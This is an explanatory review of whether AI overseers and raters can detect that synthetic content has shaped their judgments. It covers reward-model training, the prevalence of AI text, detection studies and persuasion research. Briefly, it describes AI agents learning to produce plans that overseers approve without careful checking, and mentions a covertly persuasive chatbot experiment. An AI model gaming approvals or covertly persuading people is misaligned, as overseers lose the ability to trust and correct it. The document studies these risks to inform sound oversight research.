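# Can human overseers tell when synthetic content has shaped their judgments?

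## What it would take to tell that a judgment was shaped by synthetic content

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to judge what those systems produce. Here, an overseer is anyone whose judgment helps to train, check or approve an AI system. Some overseers are paid to score answers, some vote on answers on a public website, and others are doctors, programmers or editors who check a system's work before anyone acts on it. A rater is an overseer who scores or compares outputs. Overseers now encounter a good deal of synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that an AI system wholly or largely produced. Whether they can tell when this content has shaped their judgments matters in practice because those judgments go back into the systems.

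### How a rating becomes part of a model

Suppose a rater has to choose between two answers to a medical question. The user's lower back has hurt for a week, and they ask whether to get a scan. Answer A advises them to keep moving, lists warning signs that need a doctor at once (numbness, loss of bladder control), and says that without these a scan can wait. Answer B recommends an early scan to be safe and explains what it might reveal. Over the past few months, the rater has read a lot of health articles online, many of them AI-written, without knowing which.

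Suppose the rater picks B. The company stores the choice as a preference label, a record that one person judged one output better than another. The label usually omits the rater's reasons and always omits what the rater was reading in March.

Engineers then collect many thousands of labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Training adjusts it until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected (a later section gives the formula). The original model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure changes the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for straying too far from the starting point, because a model optimised hard enough will find bad answers that score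 well. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the labels directly, but they depend just as much on the rater.

The reward model stands in for the raters on questions they never saw, and no human reads most of the answers it scores. If enough raters lean towards early scans for back pain, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that recommend testing in general, including for knee problems and headaches.

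### Three routes to the rater

The most diffuse route is ordinary reading and viewing. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated encounters with fluent health messages can shape background beliefs about risk, prevention and treatment. They point out that, unlike someone who asks a chatbot, a person who scrolls past an AI-generated health claim may never learn where it came from. They propose a mechanism but do not measure the size of the effect.

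Synthetic content can also arrive during the task. The rater might ask a chatbot about scans, read the AI summary at the top of a search page, or see an AI-written critique in the rating interface. The exposure then comes only minutes before the verdict, and the rater usually knows about it. Academic peer review offers a parallel. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. An earlier analysis had classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated or heavily AI-edited, and those reviews gave scores one point higher on average. That gap alone doesn't show that AI influenced the reviewers' judgments, since reviewers who hand the job to AI may have been more lenient to begin with.

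Finally, the answers under review can themselves shape the rater's judgments. The rater knows that every answer in the queue is synthetic, so there is nothing to detect, but Answer B may still teach the rater something about spinal discs, true or false, which the rater then uses to judge Answer A and the next fifty comparisons. Style can also influence raters. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had a language model improve passages from research papers that predate ChatGPT, then asked 20 experts in a pilot study to rate both versions. The experts found the improved versions more understandable and more exciting, even though they also voiced negative attitudes towards such models. Clarity is a fair reason to prefer an answer, but it is a mistake for the rater to treat Answer B's clarity as evidence that its claims about scans are true.

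### How much of the material is synthetic

Recent estimates run from about a tenth to about nine tenths, and much of the spread comes from what each group counted.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran detectors on them (programs that estimate from the wording whether a language model was involved). To correct for detector errors, they treated nearly all flags on pages from before 2022 as false alarms and used labelled test texts to estimate how much the detectors miss. The estimate was 33% for English pages alone and about 6% for pages on .gov and .edu addresses. The sample leaves out very short pages and anything behind a login, so it provides little evidence about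 social media.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported a much lower figure of 10% for English pages in July 2026. They used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but reported the uncorrected share of flagged pages. Visokay and colleagues found that this detector catches roughly 72% of fully AI-generated English text, and dividing 10% by 0.72 to account for the missed text gives only about 14%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the cut-off for flagging a page, the removal of short pages, and the statistical model. The level is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, but both studies show a rise since 2022.

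The share of AI text is higher among newly published pages, since the web as a whole includes decades of old text. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues drew monthly samples of new English-language websites from the Internet Archive, ran a detector on the longest paragraph of each page, and classed roughly 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Pew Research Center, which published the 10% figure, also found 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date. The firm Graphite sampled only English articles and listicles, ran 55,400 of them through three detectors, and estimated that around half of new ones have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025 (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026).

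AI-generated text is less common in newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector over 186,507 articles that 1,528 American papers published online in the summer of 2025. It marked 9.1% of all the articles, and 11.7% of those on health, as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers checked 200 of the marked articles by hand, and seven disclosed using AI.

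If the rater in the example reads only newspapers, about one in nine health articles had AI involvement, and hardly any disclosed it. If the rater reads whatever a search engine returns, the share could be much higher. A more exact figure is hard to give because the estimates count pages, not how often people read them. Visokay and colleagues estimate a share of 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites, less than half the figure for sparsely linked sites.

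The highest estimates are for scientific papers. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports signs of AI assistance in 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025. The researchers took 379 words that had become suspiciously common, such as "delves", projected each word's trend from before ChatGPT, and attributed the excess to language models. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) uses a related method and estimates 54% for astronomy papers in 2025, and at least 36% under every variation tried. Only 0.81% of those papers declared it. Both figures count papers with any trace of help, and the astronomers who declared their use nearly always described language editing. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath,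 Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter threshold and reports a much lower figure. A commercial detector flagged 11.3% of articles in *JAMA Network Open* in March 2025 as having more than a tenth of their text written by AI.

Counts of marker words also can't distinguish an author who used a model from one who absorbed its vocabulary by reading. Holzwarth and colleagues note that people who read a lot of AI prose may begin to copy its style. They expect this effect to be small and slow compared with direct editing, which is plausible, but their data can't show whether they are right.

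### What "telling" can mean

A rater who says "I can tell" might be claiming any of three abilities.

One part of this is recognising, at the time, that an item is synthetic. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a document's prose from its ideas, meaning the claims, events and organisation that its author chose. A health columnist can take an outline from a chatbot and write every sentence personally. The ideas would then be synthetic, but even a reader who is good at spotting AI prose would have little evidence of that. This case is also little studied, as 50 of the 36,427 documents that Desai and colleagues analysed combined AI ideas with human prose. A later section covers how well people recognise synthetic content in general.

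Another is source memory, which is memory for where, when or from whom one learned something. By June the rater may believe that early scans catch problems but not remember whether that came from a doctor, a friend, or an article with no byline. Source memory depends on recognition, because a rater who took an article for human work in March will, at best, remember it in June as human work.

The last ability is estimating influence, which means judging how far the material moved one's verdict. A rater could have perfect recognition and source memory and still lack it. For example, a rater might know that they read eleven AI-written articles in favour of scans, and remember each one, but not know whether they would have chosen B anyway. People can also notice that their view has changed without knowing why.

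### Influence is a difference, and one person sees half of it

Influence here means the difference between the verdict a person gives after exposure and the verdict the same person would have given without it. Write Y₁ for the first and Y₀ for the second:

influence = Y₁ − Y₀

Suppose a rater answers on a scale from −3 (B is much better) to +3 (A is much better), and gives −1. If the same rater would have given +1 without the articles, the influence is −2 and the preference label has flipped. If the rater would have given −3, the influence is +2, towards A, but the label is unchanged. If the rater would have given −1, there was no influence. The recorded rating is −1 in all three cases. The label can therefore stay the same even when the articles influenced the rating, and for a rater near the middle of the scale, a very small influence is enough to change it.

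The rater has only Y₁, because they read the articles. Nobody can observe how the same person would have judged after spending those months without them. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it applies to drugs and schooling as much as to reading.

Having a rater judge the same pair of answers in January and again in June doesn't show whether the synthetic articles they read in between changed their judgment. By June, the rater has also judged a thousand other answers and perhaps talked to a physiotherapist, and they may remember what they said in January. Introspection doesn't settle the question either, because a rater who imagines what they would have said without the articles has already read them, and the articles may shape what they imagine. The rater's answer might still be right, but it is an inference that needs some basis beyond introspection.

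Sometimes it is impossible to establish even what synthetic content a person saw. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. Although he could name his source, his doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they could not establish what the chatbot had told him.

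Researchers can detect this influence better than individuals can because they can compare groups. If they randomly assign people to see the material or not, the difference between the group averages estimates the average influence, though it can't identify which people were influenced. Abdulhai and colleagues ran a trial of this kind with 100 people writing on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of whom could use a language model. Essays by those who relied heavily on the model stayed neutral on the question nearly 70% more often. Access was random, but participants chose how much to use the model, so part of that gap may come from people with weak opinions letting it do more of the writing.

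The same researchers made a neater comparison using 86 student essays from 2021. Each student had revised a draft after expert feedback, and the researchers gave language models the same drafts and feedback. The models changed the meaning more than the students had, even when told to fix only the grammar. This is about as close as one can get to seeing both Y₁ and Y₀, because the same draft can be revised both with and without a model. But the comparison only measures changes to the text, so we still don't know whether the writer's opinion would have changed too.

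### Influence without distortion

Influence can also improve a judgment. Medical guidelines generally advise against routine early scans for ordinary back pain, so Answer A is the better one. If the AI-written articles had repeated that advice and moved the rater from B to A, the rater would have learned something true, and the label would have improved. Distortion is influence that moves a verdict away from what the evidence supports. The rater may not be able to tell by introspection whether they have learned something or been misled, because both feel like knowing something about back pain.

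It is unclear how often synthetic content misleads people. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the share of AI text on new websites in a given month and the rate of factual errors (a correlation of −0.19, p = 0.27). Russell and colleagues found that newspaper articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times more likely to contain hallucinated claims than those labelled human. These results are compatible, because a few dozen monthly averages across the whole web could easily obscure a difference that shows up between individual newspaper articles, and many human-written web pages also contain errors.

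Telling whether synthetic content distorted a rater's judgment or informed it requires a standard independent of that judgment. Judgments about back pain can be checked against guidelines and trials. For tone, tact or how much caution an answer should express, raters' preferences are often the only standard available, so it is unclear what would count as a distorted preference.

Synthetic content can weaken oversight even when it is accurate. Suppose the articles that taught the rater about scans came from a model much like the one under review. The rater's vote for Answer A is correct, but it is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rater and the model did not reach the answer independently.

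## Three answers to the question and the case for each

Researchers disagree about whether people can tell when something has shaped their judgments. Some psychologists argue that they mostly can't. Others reply that people filter what they hear fairly well, or that the influence is too small to matter. Some researchers who work with human ratings would rather measure influence by comparing people or occasions than rely on asking people about it. Much of this work isn't about raters, and some of it predates chatbots by decades, so applying it to the rater with the back-pain question takes some inference.

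### Overseers mostly cannot tell

In a 1994 article, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke used the term "mental contamination" for cases where a person has an unwanted judgment, emotion or behaviour because of mental processing they are unaware of or can't control. What counts as unwanted depends on the person's own standard. A rater who is glad to have learned about scans from health articles has nothing to correct, but a rater who was swayed by mere repetition, and would object to that, has a judgment to correct.

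Wilson and Brekke argued that people can correct such a judgment only if four conditions hold together:

1. They know that an unwanted influence is at work.
2. They want to correct for it.
3. They know its direction and its size.
4. They have enough control over their judgment to adjust it.

*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) argues that the first and third conditions are hard to meet because people see the finished impression but not how their minds produced it. The idea goes back to experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in the 1970s, which a later section covers. The paper gives the example of Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm, who interviews a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him. She wonders whether his race influenced her. Even if she badly wants to be fair, she can't tell how much of her impression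 came from his manner and how much came from his race.

The previous section's numbers show what happens when a condition fails. The rater gave −1, a mild preference for Answer B, but would have given +1 without the articles, so the influence was −2. Suppose the rater now tries to subtract it. Write Î for the rater's own estimate of the influence:

corrected rating = Y₁ − Î

error that remains = influence − Î

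| What the rater believes | Î | Corrected rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The articles had no effect | 0 | −1 | Still prefers B |
| The articles favoured A | +1 | −2 | Prefers B more strongly |
| The articles favoured B slightly | −1 | 0 | No preference |
| The articles favoured B by the true amount | −2 | +1 | Prefers A, as without the articles |
| The articles favoured B very strongly | −4 | +3 | Prefers A far too strongly |

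A rater who doesn't want to correct stays at −1, and so does one who has the right estimate but still feels that scans catch problems early. Suspicion can also cause an error, because if the articles had no influence and the rater subtracts −2 anyway, a sound vote for B becomes a vote for A.

Experimenters have warned people about a biasing influence to see whether they could avoid it. In a passage that Econlib (2010) reprints, Wilson and Brekke report that some warnings removed the bias, some led people to correct too little, some led them to correct too much, and some had no effect. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder. Once they realise that something arbitrary put the idea in their minds, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would. Econlib adds that economists might treat errors in both directions as evidence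 of rationality. Such errors would also do less harm to a company that pools many ratings, but only if they roughly cancel on the same question.

Raters may also not want to correct their judgments. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, a paper on prejudice, lists similar requirements (motivation, awareness and skill). Its discussion of regulation adds that people who think their bias is justified may even amplify it. A rater who thinks the scan articles were right has no reason to discount them.

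None of this work was about AI-generated text, but the argument carries over. A rater who reads unlabelled AI-written articles for months probably fails the first condition. One who asked a chatbot about scans five minutes ago may meet it, but still has to guess how much the answer influenced them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives a different reason for pessimism about overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own: "Oversight degrades the overseer." People who rely on an automated system get less practice at the underlying task and pay less attention, so they are least prepared when the system fails. They may then approve plans because the plans read well. If developers treat those approvals as successes and train on them, the system can learn to produce plans that people approve without careful checking.

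This argument is about lost skill and attention more than changed beliefs, though an overseer who has lost the skill to judge scans independently will also struggle to notice that an article misled them. Mitchell and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless, and their remedies include training overseers to notice when their attention is flagging.

The pessimistic case is incomplete because its four conditions don't imply anything about the size of the influence. If the articles shifted the rater's score by only a twentieth of a point, the rater's inability to correct for it would rarely matter.

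### They can tell well enough, or there is little to tell

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has done the most to develop the optimistic case. It starts from the observation that people depend on communication even though others may lie to them or be wrong. *Epistemic Vigilance*, by Sperber, Clément and colleagues, proposed that humans therefore have mental mechanisms for evaluating what others tell them. Mercier calls these mechanisms open vigilance in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021). He argues that they lead people to reject messages that clash with their beliefs, but also to change their minds when a message comes with good arguments or from a source that has earned their trust.

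Mercier, Majima and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, describe how people compare a message with their existing beliefs and are more likely to reject it the worse it fits. A good argument can overcome that resistance by showing that the surprising claim follows from things the listener already accepts. So can trust, and people tend to defer to those who seem more confident or competent than they are, or who belong to a majority. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* offers an evolutionary reason for favouring one's own beliefs. Other people may have a motive to mislead us because their interests rarely match ours perfectly, a risk we don't face with our own eyes.

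If this is right, overseers have some protection even when they can't recognise synthetic content. A rater who reads that back pain is a sign of demonic possession will reject the claim whether a person or a model wrote it. The rater might forget where the claim came from and still not believe it. Mercier concludes that people are "largely immune to mass persuasion", and that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising nearly always fail.

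I think the filter's weak point is what it lets through. Early scans for back pain sound sensible, so a plausibility check would probably pass them.

People are very trusting when little is at stake and more vigilant when more is, according to *In Trust We Trust*. A rater judging advice for a stranger's back has little to lose. Deferring to the majority could also mislead the rater. If a handful of models wrote a hundred articles recommending scans, the rater may see a hundred independent sources agreeing.

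Another version of the optimistic case is about exposure. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI-generated misinformation are overblown, and they take three of those fears in turn:

- AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, but it was already cheap and plentiful, and most people consume very little of it. Demand and attention limit how much people see, and AI increases neither.
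- AI could make misinformation more convincing, but it could also improve reliable news. Because people see so much more reliable news, the gain for misinformation would have to be 20 to 100 times larger to tip the balance.
- AI could tailor messages to individuals, but someone still has to get the messages to them, and studies of targeted political advertising find small effects at best.

They concede that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies. They also set aside the case closest to the rater's, where a well-meaning person uses AI and gets plausible but false information, because they don't see clearly how it would become a significant risk for society. That may be reasonable for society at large, but the rater's mistakes have an unusually direct route into a model. They suggest that alarm about new media comes partly from the third-person effect, people's tendency to think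 that media sway others more than themselves. The same tendency would lead overseers to underestimate how much synthetic content influences their own judgments.

Since then, AI systems have become very good at persuasion in experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat professional canvassers and champion debaters, apparently because they could supply more information faster. Simon (2026), who co-wrote the 2023 paper, accepts this but argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them.

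Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects outside the laboratory and found hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many things affect elections and advertisements differ from conversations with a chatbot. It is more telling that when one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those it targeted replied.

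Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, is more cautious. Linch puts AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, somewhere between that of the median person and that of the median professional, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch also points out that the donations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues were fractions of a pound.

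The gap between the laboratory and ordinary life is less reassuring for overseers than for other people. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants volunteer their attention to long, information-dense conversations. Raters are paid to read closely, so the attention bottleneck that may protect someone scrolling past a health article gives them little protection. However, the systems in the experiments were meant to change people's minds, and most answers in a rater's queue are not. An eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot, described in a later section, comes closer to everyday use.

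### Measure the influence from outside

A company that trains on preference labels needs to know whether synthetic content has changed those labels, and by how much. It can find out by comparing groups of raters, even if the raters don't recognize the influence on their own judgments.

Suppose a company randomly assigns half of 2,000 raters to read the scan articles, and 62% of the readers then choose Answer B, compared with 50% of the others. The articles raised the share choosing B by about 12 percentage points. That estimate would be the same even if nine in ten readers said the articles made no difference to them.

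*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about ratings in general. Training on human feedback assumes that people have preferences about the outputs, that the rating task captures them, and that pooling the ratings recovers them. The paper casts doubt on the first two assumptions, especially for questions about values, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It proposes testing ratings for consistency by showing the same item again later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or asking about the same value through different items. In the paper's data, one annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, so repeating the item revealed unstable ratings without anyone having to ask the annotator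 about them.

They also answer the objection that such tests cost too much, arguing that even a small set of repeated items provides some information. Others might blame the inconsistencies on careless raters, but they persist among people who pass attention checks. Another objection is that a richer statistical model could absorb the noise. They answer that raters with no opinion need different treatment from raters whose opinions depend on the wording, and that extra noise parameters would make the two harder to tell apart.

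However, a rater who has been influenced can still be consistent. If the articles changed the rater's mind in April and it stayed changed, the rater will give consistent answers throughout May. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their consistency tests, which someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass. To detect a lasting influence, researchers need ratings from before the exposure or from people who were never exposed.

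Sometimes the ratings may be correctable as well. *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments* builds on the finding that people judge things relative to what they have just seen. Its algorithm uses a person's sequence of ratings to estimate both their underlying impressions and the effect of recent judgments, then removes that effect. The algorithm thus makes a correction that Wilson and Brekke thought people struggle to make for themselves. But it needs a record of what the person rated earlier, and no company has such a record of everything its raters read at home.

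Mitchell and colleagues are pessimistic about overseers but also favour outside checks. They suggest planting known errors in a system's output to see whether overseers catch them, and they note that such checks still work when an overseer's judgment has declined. They think training on preferences can support oversight only if someone audits the approvals against independent measures.

Outside measurement has limits. It needs people who haven't been exposed to synthetic content, and they get harder to find as that content spreads. It also doesn't much help a doctor who has to approve a single AI-written scan report this afternoon and can't run a trial on herself. And the results could support either of the other views, by showing that the influence is tiny, as Mercier would expect, or that raters' own accounts are accurate enough to be worth collecting.

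### Where the answers part

- If people can't recognise synthetic content, they will often fail Wilson and Brekke's first condition, whereas open vigilance works on a claim whoever wrote it.
- Forgetting that an idea came from AI makes it harder to discount later, but this matters less if people judged the idea well when they first met it.
- Repetition is a problem for the optimists if it makes claims more believable without adding any reason to believe them, and a problem for everyone if warnings and labels don't undo the effect.
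- The pessimists expect people's accounts of what influenced them to be unreliable, while the optimists can accept this as long as the influence itself is small.
- Raters' verdicts should barely change with what they have seen if the optimists are right, and should change without the raters noticing if the pessimists are.
- Small influences may cancel out when a company trains a model on many raters' labels, or they may add up if most of the raters shift in the same direction.
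- The case for outside measurement depends on whether checks such as frozen references, which are unchanged items that raters score repeatedly, can separate synthetic content's influence from everything else that changes.

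## Can people recognise synthetic content when they meet it?

A rater who mistakes an AI-written health article for human work has no reason to discount it as synthetic. Researchers usually measure how often people make this mistake by showing them a mix of human and synthetic items and asking which is which.

### Hits, false alarms and bias

A hit is calling a synthetic item synthetic, and a false alarm is calling a human-made item synthetic. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, combines hits and false alarms into one figure and can mislead. Someone who can't tell synthetic items from human-made ones and always answers "human" scores 50% on a balanced test, and 90% if only one item in ten is synthetic.

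Psychologists therefore split performance into two numbers. Write H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity is 0 for a reader who flags human and synthetic items equally often, and it grows as the gap between the two rates widens. A positive c means the reader leans towards answering "human", and a negative c means they lean towards answering "synthetic".

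Suppose the rater with the back-pain question reads 1,000 health articles, half of them synthetic, with 60% hits and 40% false alarms. They flag 300 synthetic articles and 200 human ones. If they discount everything they flag and trust the rest, they still absorb 200 synthetic articles as human work, and they also discount 200 articles that people wrote. Their sensitivity is about 0.5. Other readers could have the same sensitivity but a different bias:

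| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Synthetic articles absorbed | Human articles discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 29% | 15% | 355 | 75 |
| Neutral | 60% | 40% | 200 | 200 |
| Suspicious | 85% | 71% | 75 | 355 |

A reader who merely becomes more suspicious moves down the table, trading one error for the other. Only greater sensitivity reduces both.

False alarms matter more when synthetic content is rare. If only 100 of the 1,000 articles are synthetic, which is close to the share in American newspapers, the neutral reader flags 60 synthetic articles and 360 human ones. Humans wrote six out of seven of the flagged articles.

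### How well most people do

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Seventeen, with 2,285 participants in total, found no reliable ability to beat chance. Six, with 916 participants, concluded that people could recognise synthetic content, and the other seven drew no clear conclusion. Ramos also calculated margins of error for 34 accuracy figures from these studies. Accuracy was reliably above chance in all three results on voices, three of seven on images, and two of 24 on text.

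The text figure probably understates how well people recognise synthetic text. Most studies reported only pooled results, so Ramos based the margins of error on the number of raters rather than the larger number of judgments, which made them wider. That method counts a study as inconclusive even though both of its raters, who were expert poets, picked out the AI-generated poem. It does the same for a study in which two admissions raters identified AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Ten of the text studies had 20 raters or fewer. Even so, average accuracy was only 58% for the application statements, manuscripts and essays in the review.

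Professional knowledge was often little help. In the study closest to the back-pain example, Zanardo and colleagues asked five medical professionals to judge reports on MRI scans of the lower back, and Ramos puts the professionals' accuracy at 78%. But 20 experienced oral surgeons judged the authorship of manuscripts correctly only 54% of the time, and 45 licensed mental-health clinicians could not distinguish AI-written psychological advice from experts' advice. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human-written ones, which gives them almost exactly the same sensitivity as the neutral reader.

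*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments on news articles from six families of language models and found that people could not distinguish them from human writing, whatever the model's size. Readers' knowledge of the subject predicted their accuracy better than their political views did. Fatigue also limited how long people could keep detecting AI text, which is a concern for anyone who rates answers all day.

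People may be worst at recognising true synthetic articles. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants identified the origin of 58.6% of fake AI-generated items but only 44.6% of truthful ones, perhaps because they treated falsehood as a sign of AI. If so, readers who discount articles they think are AI-generated will discount the false ones more often, which makes their poor detection less harmful. But their agreement with a model like the one that wrote the articles would be no more independent.

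The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 independent experts, describes two experiments in which people often mistook AI for humans. In one, participants mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In the other, listeners took AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Both figures count only the AI content that people missed. Without knowing how often people doubted real humans, we can't tell how much of the 77% comes from poor sensitivity and how much from a habit of assuming that one is talking to a person. Ramos's review lists the voice experiment among the results reliably above chance. The two findings can be consistent, since a listener may be able to hear that some voices are artificial and still take a good clone for the person it imitates.

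Older experiments gave similar results with weaker models. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites accuracy of 50 to 52% across six experiments in which 4,600 people judged personal profiles and similar texts. One reason, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026), is that people trust intuitive but mistaken cues, such as the idea that personal pronouns point to a human author.

### Images depend on the generator

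In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 lay people to judge ten real and ten synthetic photographs each. The images showed things common in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure", participants flagged 65.4% of the synthetic images and 35.8% of the real ones as synthetic.

Detection rates varied widely by generator. People caught 93% of the images from the easiest of the six, but only 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51% from Flux-2-Max. They flagged only 35.8% of real photographs as synthetic, which indicates some sensitivity to the Gemini images (a d′ of about 0.3), though it would be little use to someone judging a single picture. Tan and colleagues call the two low detection rates indistinguishable from chance, which is slightly too pessimistic because the proper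 comparison is the 35.8% false-alarm rate.

People did worst on real receipts, mistaking 51.3% of them for synthetic ones. In their written reasons, they cited creases, warping and uneven text, which are normal in crumpled receipts. Looking more carefully would not have helped, because they were already looking closely and misreading what they saw. They did better when a scene made no practical sense. One participant rejected a synthetic picture of burnt toast beside fresh tomatoes because nobody would serve them together.

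Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 people were 54% accurate when judging portraits from the image generator Midjourney. Pavão picked the most convincing of several outputs for each prompt, so the result doesn't apply to typical AI images. It may apply fairly well to the AI images people see online, since people who post them are likely to choose good ones.

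The two image studies seem to conflict on whether looking longer helps. Pavão's participants took about seven seconds on average and did better when they took more time. In the study by Tan and colleagues, accuracy fell from 72% for the fastest fifth of answers to 61% for the slowest, but even the fastest fifth took a median of 12 seconds. Perhaps a glance is too short to judge an image, and the images people spend more than a minute on are harder.

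### Some readers are very good at it

The strongest evidence that people can recognise synthetic text comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. (Russell and Karpinska also worked on the newspaper study in the first section.) They hired nine freelancers to judge whether English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a person or a language model. Half the articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. The other half were written by a language model, each with the same title and subtitle as one of the published articles.

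Four of the freelancers didn't use language models for writing. They flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. The other five often used models for writing and editing. On the same 60 articles, they flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 3.3% of the human ones, without any training or feedback. In the 1,000-article example, a reader with those rates would accept about 37 synthetic articles as human-written and wrongly discount about 17 human ones.

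These five experts went on to judge 300 articles in all, and their majority vote was wrong about one. It never marked a human article as AI-generated.

Russell and colleagues asked for a written explanation with every judgment, which shows what the experts were looking at:

- About 53% of explanations mentioned vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament".
- About 36% mentioned sentence structure, including lists of exactly three items and the pattern "not only ... but also".
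- Grammar came up in 25%. The experts knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models, whereas the non-experts believed the reverse.
- Quotations came up in 22%, often because every person in the article spoke in the same formal voice.

The experts favoured different clues. Only one noticed how often the models named people Emily or Sarah, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained one of those names. These differences probably help to explain why the group outperformed its members.

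The researchers then tried to disguise the AI text. Paraphrasing it made little difference to detection. They also paid the experts to list the clues they used, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-Pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed it. The experts' majority vote was still right on all 60 articles in that batch, though they felt less sure.

One of the five did much worse than the vote suggests. This person caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 16.7% of those by o1-Pro and none of the disguised ones. They had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both. Their false-alarm rate stayed near zero, so they may have had no sign that anything was wrong. A rater working alone has no colleagues whose votes could correct such mistakes.

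Five people are also a small sample, and the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top scorer. The models date from 2024 and are now several generations old. The result shows that people could detect article-length prose from those models almost perfectly, but it leaves open how well the same people would do with today's models.

Other findings suggest that frequent AI use alone isn't enough. Bengio and colleagues conclude that people who know about AI or use it often "are just as likely to be deceived", citing an experiment with live chat. Frequency of AI use also made no significant difference in an experiment on Czech texts, which the next part describes. The most likely explanation for the experts' better results is that they had spent their time working on AI prose, while many frequent users only ask questions and read the answers. The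 experts also read whole articles, while the Czech passages were about 100 words long.

### Feedback helps, and confidence can mislead

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether 254 Czech speakers could learn to spot AI text. Each participant read 17 pairs of short passages, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. Half found out after each pair whether they were right. This group averaged 65.1% correct and improved during the session, while the others averaged 55.4%.

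Among other things, the feedback weakened people's tendency to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times higher when the human passage was the one they found easier to read. With feedback, they were about three times higher. If synthetic text reads smoothly, as the improved research papers in Miletić and Falk's pilot did, raters who make this assumption will take its smoothness as a sign of human authorship.

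Even the trained group was wrong about a third of the time, though the task was easier than spotting synthetic text in ordinary reading. They knew that exactly one passage in each pair was synthetic, and they had practised on text from the same model that produced the synthetic test passages. The experiment doesn't show whether the skill lasts or carries over to other models.

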